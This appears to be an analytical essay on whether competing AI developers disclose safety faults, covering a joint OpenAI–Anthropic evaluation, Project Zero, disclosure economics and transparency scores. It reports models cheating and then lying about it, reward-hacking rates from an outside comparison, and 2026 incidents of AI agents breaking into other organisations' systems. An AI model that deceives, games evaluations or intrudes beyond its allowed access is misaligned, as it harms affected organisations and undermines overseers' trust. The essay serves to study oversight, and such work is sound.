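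The largest difference was in how the models handled facts they might not know. Without web access, the Claude models declined up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini nearly always answered and made more mistakes. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 12 right has the same ratio as one that answers 95 and gets 38 right. The second model is more useful, but it gives 57 wrong answers instead of 18.

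OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would cheat or break a promise and then lie about it. o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often. o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did so most often, so OpenAI and Anthropic each had one of the best models and one of the worst.

Although the two companies compete, each published findings that hurt itself. The clearest example is OpenAI's treatment of the jailbreak scores. Its automatic grader rated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked Claude's polite refusals as compliance. A hostile critic could have published the raw scores, and few readers would have caught the error.

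The error also shows that a rival's test can mislead unintentionally. Anthropic ran many of its tests with a text-only system built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's instruction-following tests used attacks it had collected against its own models, which probably made Claude look better. Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as an exact ranking.

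The two companies arranged the publication together, exchanging results beforehand to avoid serious misunderstandings and releasing both reports on 27 August. Because each company's bad news came out on the same day as its rival's, neither could expect to win many customers from the other. This arrangement avoided the problem of retaliation, but it also means that the exercise provides little evidence of whether a company will expose a rival that hasn't agreed to it.

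It is hard to say how much effect the tests had. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was much better on sycophancy, and Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 weeks before the reports appeared, and said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. The exercise gave the public useful detail about known faults, but it came late. GPT-4o had been on sale for more than a year when people read how readily it helped with dangerous requests.

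Shortly after the tests, and before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Wired reported at the time that Anthropic would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, so the ban was aimed at product work. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, still hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", and both companies said they planned to extend it.

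Bowman and colleagues were less hopeful, and expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because the exercises take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought that publishing the tests, so that anyone could run them, would have a wider effect.

### The second round that stalled

No second exercise appears to have taken place by early December 2026. But earlier in the year the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's summary of a report by The Information. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

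Accounts of what happened next differ. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account fits better with the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and with the lack of any announcement since.

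Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests three obstacles to rivals testing each other's models. A developer that lets a rival probe its model reveals its weak points to the company best able to exploit them. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). A written warning from a rival becomes evidence in court if the developer releases the model anyway and someone is harmed.

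The first two are weaker than they look for this deal. A promise not to retain data would address much of the distillation problem, and any paying customer can already probe a commercial model. Liability is harder to get around, because a developer that joins a testing scheme collects written warnings that it would avoid by staying out. Two companies might accept this if both were equally exposed to liability, but by September OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lawyers at both had unusual reasons to avoid new paperwork, though nobody outside the companies knows whether that is why the talks ended.

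Musk wanted to go further, and on 14 September he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies run safety tests on one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. This might have caught a fault like the one in Astra 6.1. Musk said his rivals had not agreed. His own company had received its failing safety grade two months earlier, and because people already think poorly of a weak performer, it has less to lose from being tested alongside the leaders.

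In November, OpenAI instead signed agreements with four outside evaluators, none of which sells a competing model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, the evaluators can see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, which no developer would show a competitor.

### What rivals said in 2026

The most detailed criticism of a rival that became public in 2026 was about revenue accounting. OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic overstated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. Anthropic counted all customer payments, including the share that later went to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counted only what was left after paying Microsoft. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice.

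OpenAI's incentives explain this criticism well. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same investors, who could check the argument, and it didn't use the method it was criticizing. The accusation could therefore hurt Anthropic without making investors doubt OpenAI's own figures. Few safety faults let a developer accuse a competitor without raising doubts about itself, because the developers build similar models in similar ways.

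The developers' arguments about safety were mostly about events that were already public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Sam Altman*, he gave the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one reason for his growing concern, and warned that a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue by then, so the leader was pointing to a follower's failure. The essay added no new evidence about the attack.

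Within hours of Dario Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The proposal also applied to Amodei's own company, which probably made it easier for the others to accept than a plain accusation would have been.

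The reaction to the essay also showed how quickly alarm spreads between companies. On the next trading day, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10% in Tokyo, and those of the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell by more than 6% and 4%, La Tercera reported. Investors may have been reacting more to the prospect of slower chip spending than to doubts about safety. Either way, one developer's warning lowered the share prices of companies that had done nothing wrong, and a developer about to sell its own shares would have to take that into account.

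At a conference in San Francisco that month, Altman in turn criticised unnamed companies that say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", according to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’*. Listeners could easily have thought of Anthropic, which had withdrawn a safety pledge partly because of pressure from competitors. In October he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development, as Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. He argued that the world should accept some scams, misuse and hacking in return for the benefits of AI, though he did not extend this to catastrophic risks. This disagreement was about policy, and customers could learn nothing from it about either company's models.

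The best opportunity to attack Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, when an interviewer at a New York Times conference asked Altman about the company's safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied, according to TheWrap. He blamed the race between the companies, said more caution was needed, and called for shared standards and more openness among competitors.

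The speaker from OpenAI, which trails Anthropic, was invited to criticise it before a huge audience the day before its listing, when it was most exposed, and he said that he didn't know. He may have been holding back. California had sued OpenAI two days earlier over its failure to contain its own systems, so Anthropic could easily have answered an attack by pointing to the lawsuit, and OpenAI still plans to sell shares to the public one day. But the simplest explanation is that he really didn't know, because a rival can't see what happens inside Anthropic. If so, OpenAI can't police the part of Anthropic's work where the most serious faults may lie. The remark did no visible damage to the listing.

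Rivals can measure a released model, however, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their silence. In December the start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models cheat on a task to get a high score, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Either company could have run a similar test on its competitors and advertised the result, but the published comparison came from an outside tester, as it had with cigarette tar.

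There is some evidence that customers respond to differences between developers. In early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over a contract, and OpenAI signed one of its own. Anthropic's app then rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. So a developer could gain users, at least for a while, by looking more principled than its rival on a question that was easy to follow.

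Of these cases, only the 2025 cross-evaluation produced new test results about a rival's models, and it needed the rival's consent. Half a dozen public episodes are too few to support a rule about leaders and followers. OpenAI led in 2025 and trailed in 2026, and over the same months its agents began breaking into other companies' systems, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the lead from that of the scandal. The public record also leaves out private warnings. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model may email someone there, and if the competitor fixes it quietly, neither company has much reason to mention it. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a case in which the researcher said nothing.

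### Why Google can test Windows but not Claude

The software industry has a better arrangement. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including products made by Apple, Microsoft and Google itself. When it finds a flaw, it privately tells the maker, which then has 90 days to fix it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. Under rules it adopted in 2021, Project Zero waits another 30 days if the maker meets the deadline, so that users can install the fix. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

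Most makers meet the deadline. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero wrote in 2022 that the team had reported 376 flaws to makers under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021, and that 93.4% of them had been fixed. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. These results are not all due to the rule, because companies would have fixed many of the flaws without a deadline and have also become faster at fixing software for other reasons.

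Competitors have objected to how Google's Project Zero discloses flaws. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, a senior security manager at Microsoft, complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. The next month Google improved the rule in response, adding a 14-day grace period for software makers with a fix on the way, but it kept the deadline.

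Project Zero solves several of the problems that keep AI developers quiet about each other's faults. The team has permanent funding, so Google doesn't have to decide each time whether exposing a fault will bring in enough customers to cover the cost. The team's deadline for publishing faults applies to every company, including Google, which makes it harder for a target to treat publication as an attack and retaliate. The maker learns of the fault before the public does and can avoid embarrassment by fixing it quickly.

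It also shows that a dominant company will sometimes pay to find faults in other companies' products. One reason, which the simple example leaves out, is that people reach Google's search engine and email through Windows computers and iPhones, so a security flaw in those products endangers Google's own customers. This reason is weaker for AI developers but still applies, because a rival's agents could break into their systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face.

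To inspect a competitor's product, Project Zero mainly needs a copy of it, not a special legal right. Its researchers can install Windows on their own computers and take it apart for months, and Microsoft can't watch them or switch it off. Claude and ChatGPT, however, run on computers that their developers control, so a tester needs an account. The developer can see every request and close the account whenever it likes.

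Anthropic's commercial terms have forbidden customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI's terms have contained a similar ban and have also forbidden users to bypass safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. These rules have a legitimate purpose, since a rival that runs a large safety test also collects answers it could train on. But they give a developer contractual grounds to stop a competitor's tests, so thorough testing can last only as long as the tested company allows it. When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, each needed the other's help even to get past the outer filters.

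The exception is models with weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. A rival can run such a model on its own machines, and the developer can't cut off access. As far as access goes, Project Zero's method would work almost unchanged on these models, although some licences set their own conditions.

A deadline would still be harder to apply to AI models. A software flaw usually has a definite fix, and the person who found it can check that the attack no longer works. Sycophancy has no such fix, because a developer can make a model flatter users less often and the two companies may still disagree about whether it has done enough or whether the test was fair. A 90-day rule for AI models would need a narrower target, such as one jailbreak that reliably gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon. A rival could describe the jailbreak precisely and,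 if its account was still open, try it again on the 91st day.

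## Why competition can make firms say less about their own products

Customers depend mostly on what a developer publishes about itself for information that rivals can't get by testing from outside. Competition seems likely to help here too, because a company with a safe product wants buyers to know it. Economic theory starts from the stronger claim that nearly every seller will reveal its quality, whether or not it has competitors.

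### How silence unravels

Suppose a developer's model has a safety level from 1 to 5, and buyers consider each level equally likely. They will pay $1 million times the level they expect. The developer knows the level and can either publish proof of it or say nothing.

If buyers drew no conclusion from silence, they would expect the average, level 3, and pay a silent developer $3 million. A developer at level 4 or 5 would therefore publish its proof and collect $4 million or $5 million. Buyers would then realise that a silent developer must be at level 1, 2 or 3 and pay it $2 million, so a developer at level 3 would publish too. That would leave only levels 1 and 2 silent, and buyers would pay $1.5 million, so a developer at level 2 would also publish. Only a developer at level 1 would gain nothing by publishing, so buyers would know that a silent developer is at level 1.

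Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It depends on several conditions, and if they always held, laws that force companies to disclose would be redundant. Small changes to the example show what happens when a condition fails.

Buyers have to be able to check the proof. If a developer at level 2 could publish a convincing report claiming level 5, buyers would learn to ignore reports and go back to paying a price based on the average level.

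Publishing also has to be free. If it costs $0.8 million in staff time and legal risk, a developer at level 2 won't pay that to raise its price from $1.5 million to $2 million. Developers at levels 1 and 2 then both stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart.

Whether a developer discloses also depends on how suspicious buyers are. Suppose half of them reason correctly and the other half assume that a silent developer is average. Silence then earns $2.25 million on average, more than a developer at level 2 could earn by telling the truth.

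Finally, buyers must know that the developer has tested its model. If half of all developers never tested theirs, a silent developer might have a bad result or no result. Alert buyers would then pay it about $2.6 million, and they couldn't tell a silent developer that had found level 2 from one that had never tested. A disclosure law can make this worse. Li and Peeters (2013), in *Rivalry information acquisition and disclosure*, recount a result from 1985 in which sellers who must reveal whatever they know choose not to find out, because they can then credibly claim ignorance.

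Companies don't behave as if the simple argument were true. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, note that American used-car dealers fought mandatory inspections in 1976, restaurants fought hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals fought compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. If only the worst seller in each trade gained from silence, it is hard to see why the whole trade would fight disclosure.

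### How a rival can make silence pay

The developer in the example had no competitor. Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, showed that adding one can stop the unravelling even when disclosure costs nothing. In his model, two companies know the quality of both products, and customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The better company always discloses, but the weaker one does so only if its quality is in a middle range, according to Levin, Peck and Ye's summary of the model in *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (2009).

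A company with a poor product has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its quality, but a company with a very good product can have a reason too. A standard pricing model with invented figures shows why. Suppose the keenest buyer would pay up to $100 for the better product and $90 for the weaker one. Other buyers would pay proportionally less, spread evenly down to nothing, and production costs nothing. If everyone knows the quality of both products, they are so alike that a small price cut wins many customers, and competition pushes prices down to about $6 for the better product and $3 for the weaker one.

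Now suppose the weaker company says nothing. Buyers know that both very poor and very good runners-up keep quiet, so they expect something in between, worth perhaps $50 to the keenest buyer. The two products no longer look like substitutes, and prices settle at about $29 and $7. The weaker company sells to 29% of buyers instead of 32%, but its profit more than doubles. The better company's profit almost quadruples, so it has no reason to correct the buyers' mistake. Customers lose, and Board concludes that a law requiring disclosure can benefit them at the companies' expense.

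In Hotz and Xiao's model, even a company with a high-quality product may hide the fact to avoid competing on price. Each buyer lives nearer to one seller than the other, and some want the best product while others want one that is good enough. For example, if two restaurants are at opposite ends of a town and diners know little about either kitchen, most go to the nearer one. If one restaurant proves that its kitchen is spotless, diners may become more willing to cross town, and both restaurants then cut prices to win the same people. Whether this happens depends on how many diners of each kind there are, so Hotz and Xiao show only that silence is possible.

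Levin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, each company knows only its own quality, and disclosure costs money. They find that a cartel that owns both products discloses more than two competing companies do.

An example, again with invented figures, shows why. A hundred buyers differ in which of two companies' products suits them, and the most loyal would need a $10 discount to switch. At first the products seem equally good, so each company charges $10 and sells to 50 people. One company could prove that its product is worth $3 more to everybody than buyers think. If it does, its rival cuts its price to $9, so the company can raise its own price only to $11. It then sells to 55 people and takes in $605 instead of $500.

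A cartel doesn't have to worry about a rival's price cut, so it would raise the price of the better product by $2.25. It could also charge $0.75 more for the other, because the buyers who still choose it are the ones who like it most. Its revenue would rise by $161. If the proof costs $130 to produce, the cartel will publish it, but the competing company won't, because it would gain only $105.

Levin and colleagues add that both the cartel and the competitors disclose more than is best for society as a whole, but less than is best for consumers. The finding about society doesn't apply to AI safety, because in their model a bad product can harm only its buyers.

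*Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* (Guo and Zhao, 2009) also found that two competitors reveal less than a monopolist, and it examined what happens when one company discloses before the other. The first company reveals less than it would if both had to decide at once. The second reveals even less if disclosure is cheap, but more if it is expensive. AI developers publish one after another, with each new model, so their situation is closer to this sequential version. But the company that goes first need not be the larger one, so the result doesn't predict whether a dominant developer will be more open than its rivals.

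Competition has the opposite effect in at least one model. Janssen and Teteryanikova, in *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, studied products that differ in variety rather than quality, such as vanilla and chocolate ice cream. A single seller may keep its variety secret, but with two competitors, both reveal everything in every equilibrium. This is plausibly because disclosure lets each company keep the customers who like its variety, who would otherwise compare on price alone.

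The results depend on whether disclosure makes competing products look more alike or less. Nearly everyone prefers a safer AI model to a more dangerous one, so safety is a matter of quality rather than taste, and Janssen and Teteryatnikova's reassuring result doesn't cover it. A developer that is much safer than its competitors gains by proving it. But when two developers are about equally safe, proof may only lead customers to choose on price, and the slightly less safe developer does best to stay vague.

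The effect of competition on disclosure also depends on how much companies know about each other. Li and Peeters note that companies know each other's quality in the models of Board and of Hotz and Xiao, but not in the model of Levin and colleagues. Sam Altman said in November that he didn't know what Anthropic was doing about safety, which suggests that the Levin model is the better guide to faults inside a company. In that model, competitors keep quiet because disclosure is expensive and they can't capture enough of its value, so they would publish more if disclosure became cheaper.

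Competition also increases disclosure when buyers can't be sure that a company knows the quality of its own product, according to work by Stivers that Levin and colleagues mention. AI customers are usually in that position, since they seldom know which tests a developer ran.

### A laboratory and a health insurance market

Theory is divided, so much of the question has to be settled by evidence. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran the five-level game with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one.

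In one treatment, each receiver faced a single sender. In the other, two senders each had a number, and the receiver guessed both numbers and picked a favourite sender, who had a 75% chance of being the one who got paid. Everyone played 30 rounds, with no feedback between rounds. The table shows, for each number, the share of senders who revealed it.

| Sender's number | One sender | Two competing senders |
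|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

If unravelling were complete, every row except the first would show 100%. Competition moved senders closer to that, mostly those with mediocre numbers (a 2 or a 3). They had good reason to reveal them, because when only one of the two senders revealed a number, receivers picked that sender 97% of the time.

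But competition did not make receivers more suspicious when a sender hid a number. They guessed that a hidden number was about 2.3 when there was one sender and 2.2 when there were two. The true averages were 1.9 and 1.6, so receivers overestimated by more under competition. A lone sender with a 2 did better by hiding it, and three quarters of such senders did. Receivers still earned more under competition because they saw more numbers.

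Senders in Sheth's experiment competed to be chosen but didn't set prices, so there could be no price war like the one that keeps Board's companies from disclosing information about their products. The experiment shows how competition affects disclosure when customers reward openness and price isn't a factor.

Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, found the opposite in a real market, that of American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are health insurance plans that limit the doctors a patient can see. Patients can't easily judge the care they will get. In 1991 an independent non-profit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, began inspecting any plan that applied and publishing the results, including refusals. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the inspection cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998 only 36% of plans had applied.

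Jin followed 901 plans from 1991 to 1998. After allowing for differences in costs and in local demand for quality, she found that a plan with one more competitor was about 10% less likely to apply for accreditation at any given time. In counties with more plans, the first application came sooner, and it was more likely that at least one plan had applied. But a smaller share of the plans applied, and it was much rarer for all of them to do so. Jin suggests that a few plans used accreditation to stand out, and the others then preferred to compete in some other way.

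That pattern is good enough for a patient who only wants to find one inspected plan, but it is much less useful for AI safety, because a dangerous fault can harm people who chose a different developer. If a rogue agent breaks into someone's systems, another developer's published test results do not protect them.

Jin's figures also suggest that large companies disclose more readily. The 36% of plans that had applied by 1998 covered 69% of patients, so on average they were about four times the size of the rest. An inspection costs a large plan less per customer, and the same should be true of a safety report from a developer with hundreds of millions of users.

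Jin calls her main result a correlation. Plans that were willing to disclose may have preferred to enter areas with little competition, and patients had other ways to compare plans. Still, this was a market with real prices and a trusted inspector, and disclosure was less common where plans had more competitors.

### What AI developers publish

System cards, in which developers report on their own models, meet few of the conditions for unravelling. Outsiders don't know which tests the developer ran but left out, and they can seldom repeat the ones it reports. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising a Stanford report, notes that developers rarely release their training code, which makes results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

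The broadest measure of this openness is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The scores, published in December 2025, describe each company's main model as of May 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported them as current in October 2026.

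Many of the 100 questions, such as how much water a data centre used, have little to do with safety. Ten deal specifically with risks and safeguards, though several others also concern safety, such as whether the developer discloses cases of misuse. Five of the ten cover what the developer discloses about the model's risks and how it tested for them, and the other five cover its safeguards, including protection against theft of the model. The last column of the table shows how many of these ten each developer satisfied.

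| Developer | Score in 2025 (of 100) | Change since 2024 | Risk and safeguard questions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | up | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | up | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 1 |
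| Midjourney | 14 | new | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | new | 0 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, but that exaggerates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues had made the index harder by writing 55 new questions, tightening others and keeping only nine unchanged. Also, only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to prepare their own report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was one of those that stopped, so the researchers had to look for its disclosures themselves and may have missed some.

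Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released its main model, Llama 4, without a technical report, and that Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it.

The 13 developers are much more open about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve published the results of capability tests. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues argue that this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk can help a customer who later sues.

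They also found that the four developers who sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) disclose far more, averaging 68 points against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. One explanation is that a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk, so it asks questions before it signs. This fits the theory, since unravelling depends on buyers treating silence as a warning. But Amazon scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness, and four companies are a small sample.

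### Whether leaders or followers disclose more

The total scores show no clear pattern. The three most open developers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all far from the frontier, but so is Midjourney, which shares last place. OpenAI, which led the market in revenue and valuation in mid-2025, came seventh.

The order is different on the ten questions about risks and safeguards, where OpenAI and Anthropic tied for second behind IBM, well ahead of Google and Meta. xAI satisfied none of the ten, even before it released Grok 4 without a system card. So the two developers with the most at stake commercially told the public more about these subjects than their large rivals did, which agrees with Jin's finding about large health plans. But this is a single snapshot of a few companies, and Google, which has more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, doesn't fit the pattern.

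Leading the market does not seem to have made anyone more open. Among the six developers in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year when it was the clear market leader. Anthropic scored slightly higher than OpenAI in 2024, long before it had more revenue, so its present market position can't explain its openness.

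The Future of Life Institute's safety grades of July 2026, which put Anthropic first, are newer, but information sharing was only one of their six categories. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and all four finished in the bottom half. Their silence probably lowered their grades, because the reviewers relied partly on what the companies told them. The institute therefore behaved more like the ideal sceptical buyer than most customers do. Even so, the four companies seem not to have valued a better grade enough to reply.

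OpenAI and Anthropic made similar disclosures, getting the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the things OpenAI did. Amazon and Google matched on 82 questions. These four and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that each large developer wants to avoid an embarrassing score but gains little from a very good one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members publish.

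Similarly, the health plans Jin studied tended, weakly, to match their competitors' decisions about applying for accreditation when they had few competitors, and set out to be different only in crowded markets. Few developers compete at the frontier of AI, so if the comparison holds, they will probably keep publishing about as much as each other. If one starts publishing more or less, the rest may follow.

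### What rivals could copy

An AI developer that explains how it built a model may help competitors build a better one, whereas a health plan gives away no trade secrets by passing an inspection. This gives AI developers a reason to disclose less, and the reason gets stronger as their lead grows. The details that IBM and Writer disclosed about their models gave frontier competitors little to copy. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and described how it had divided the money between data, experiments and training. Writer said its own model cost $7 million to $8 million.

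The developers thought to use the most computing power reveal the least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies see their investment in computing as a main advantage over competitors and deliberately keep it secret. Several developers also face copyright lawsuits over their training data, which gives them a reason besides fear of copying to keep quiet about how they make their models.

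Anthropic satisfied only 3 of the 34 questions about data, computing and other ingredients, but 43 of the other 66. OpenAI satisfied at most 3 of the ingredient questions and about half of the rest. For the most part, then, these two companies hide what a competitor could use and are more open about what a customer or safety researcher would ask. A developer can publish how often its model helped with a dangerous request, or describe an accident, without teaching anyone how to train a model.

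Developers sometimes cite security as a reason for saying little, but that reason deserves some scepticism. Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their models from theft, which is among the most sensitive security topics, in enough detail to satisfy Wan and colleagues, yet both cited security to justify gaps elsewhere in the index.

The conflict is harder to avoid when outsiders want to check a safety result. A model may pass a safety test without being any safer if its training data included the test questions. To rule this out, someone has to compare the test with the training data, which is among the things a developer least wants a rival to see. None of the 13 developers, not even IBM, disclosed how much the two overlapped.

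## When bad news comes out: delay and clustered disclosure

Besides publishing what it knows or keeping it secret, the developer can publish later, and it has several reasons to wait. An investigation may show that a fault did less harm than staff first thought, or engineers may fix it, so that the developer can announce the problem and the fix together. Meanwhile, customers can't punish the developer for withholding news they don't know it has. A rival may also disclose its own news first. Good news may improve the whole industry's reputation, while bad news would mean the developer isn't alone when it admits its own problem.

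### Waiting for someone else's news

In the five-level example, if only half of all developers have tested their models, a developer that stays silent gets about $2.6 million a year. In that case, a developer that has found level 2 stays silent, and one that has found level 3 publishes and gets $3 million.

Silence looks worse as time passes because buyers think it increasingly likely that the developer has tested its model. Once they put that chance above five in six, a silent developer gets less than $2 million, so even a developer at level 2 publishes. *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability* (Back, Carlin and Kazempour, 2021) derives the same pattern for a single company with traded shares. Investors steadily lower the share price while the company says nothing, and the company speaks when the price falls to what it knows it is worth.

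In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) studied when companies disclose their own news if public news about the whole market is expected. In their model, managers want to keep the share price high for as long as possible because their pay depends on it, and investors can't tell whether managers have learned anything yet. A company can't take back a disclosure, so disclosing now gives up the chance that the public news will raise its share price more than its own news could.

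Suppose that news about AI safety in general is due in a month and is equally likely to be good or bad. After bad news, buyers would believe that an untested model has a 35% chance of being at each of the two lowest levels and a 5% chance of being at each of the two highest. Good news would reverse these figures, and the chance of level 3 would stay at 20% either way.

| Public news | Yearly price of a silent developer | Levels that do better by publishing |
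|---|---|---|
| None expected | $2.6 million | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Bad | $1.8 million | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Good | $3.6 million | 4 and 5 |

A developer at level 3 would publish today if no news were coming, but it does better to wait if news is a month away. Waiting costs it about $30,000 in income that month. If the news is good, it can stay silent and earn about $530,000 more over the next eleven months than if it had published. If the news is bad, it publishes then and earns the same $3 million a year it would have earned by publishing today.

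So only developers at levels 4 and 5 publish before the news. If the news is bad, those at levels 2 and 3, who make up 55% of the developers that have tested their models, publish immediately afterward. If it is good, nobody else publishes. This is the main result of Acharya and colleagues: bad public news sets off more announcements, and good news slows them down. To their surprise, it holds only if companies can also disclose before the news arrives. In this example, if nobody could disclose early, developers at levels 4 and 5 would also publish after the news, and about as many developers would publish after good news (70%) as after bad (65%).

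Real companies seem to behave this way. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Acharya notes that warnings of poor earnings tend to bunch within an industry, while good news does not.

In AI, much of the public news comes from competitors, who choose when to release it. Back and colleagues solved a version of the disclosure problem with two companies, in which each may wait in the hope that the other will announce something good. This extra reason to wait disappears if the companies' fortunes are unrelated, because investors then learn nothing about the silent company from its rival's announcement. It also disappears if their fortunes are identical, because the announcement then reveals exactly what the silent company knows. It is strongest somewhere in between, which is plausibly where AI developers are, since they build similar models but test and contain them differently. When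 the first company's announcement is relatively bad, the second follows sooner on average. *American Disclosure Options*, a later paper by Back, Carlin and colleagues, reports that the timing of real earnings announcements fits this account.

In all of these models, a company discloses only when the truth is better than what people have come to assume. The developer at level 2 publishes because buyers have started to fear worse, while the one at level 1 stays silent. A burst of safety disclosures after a scandal would therefore leave out the worst cases.

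### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had entered other organisations' systems during tests. A fourth case became public in September.

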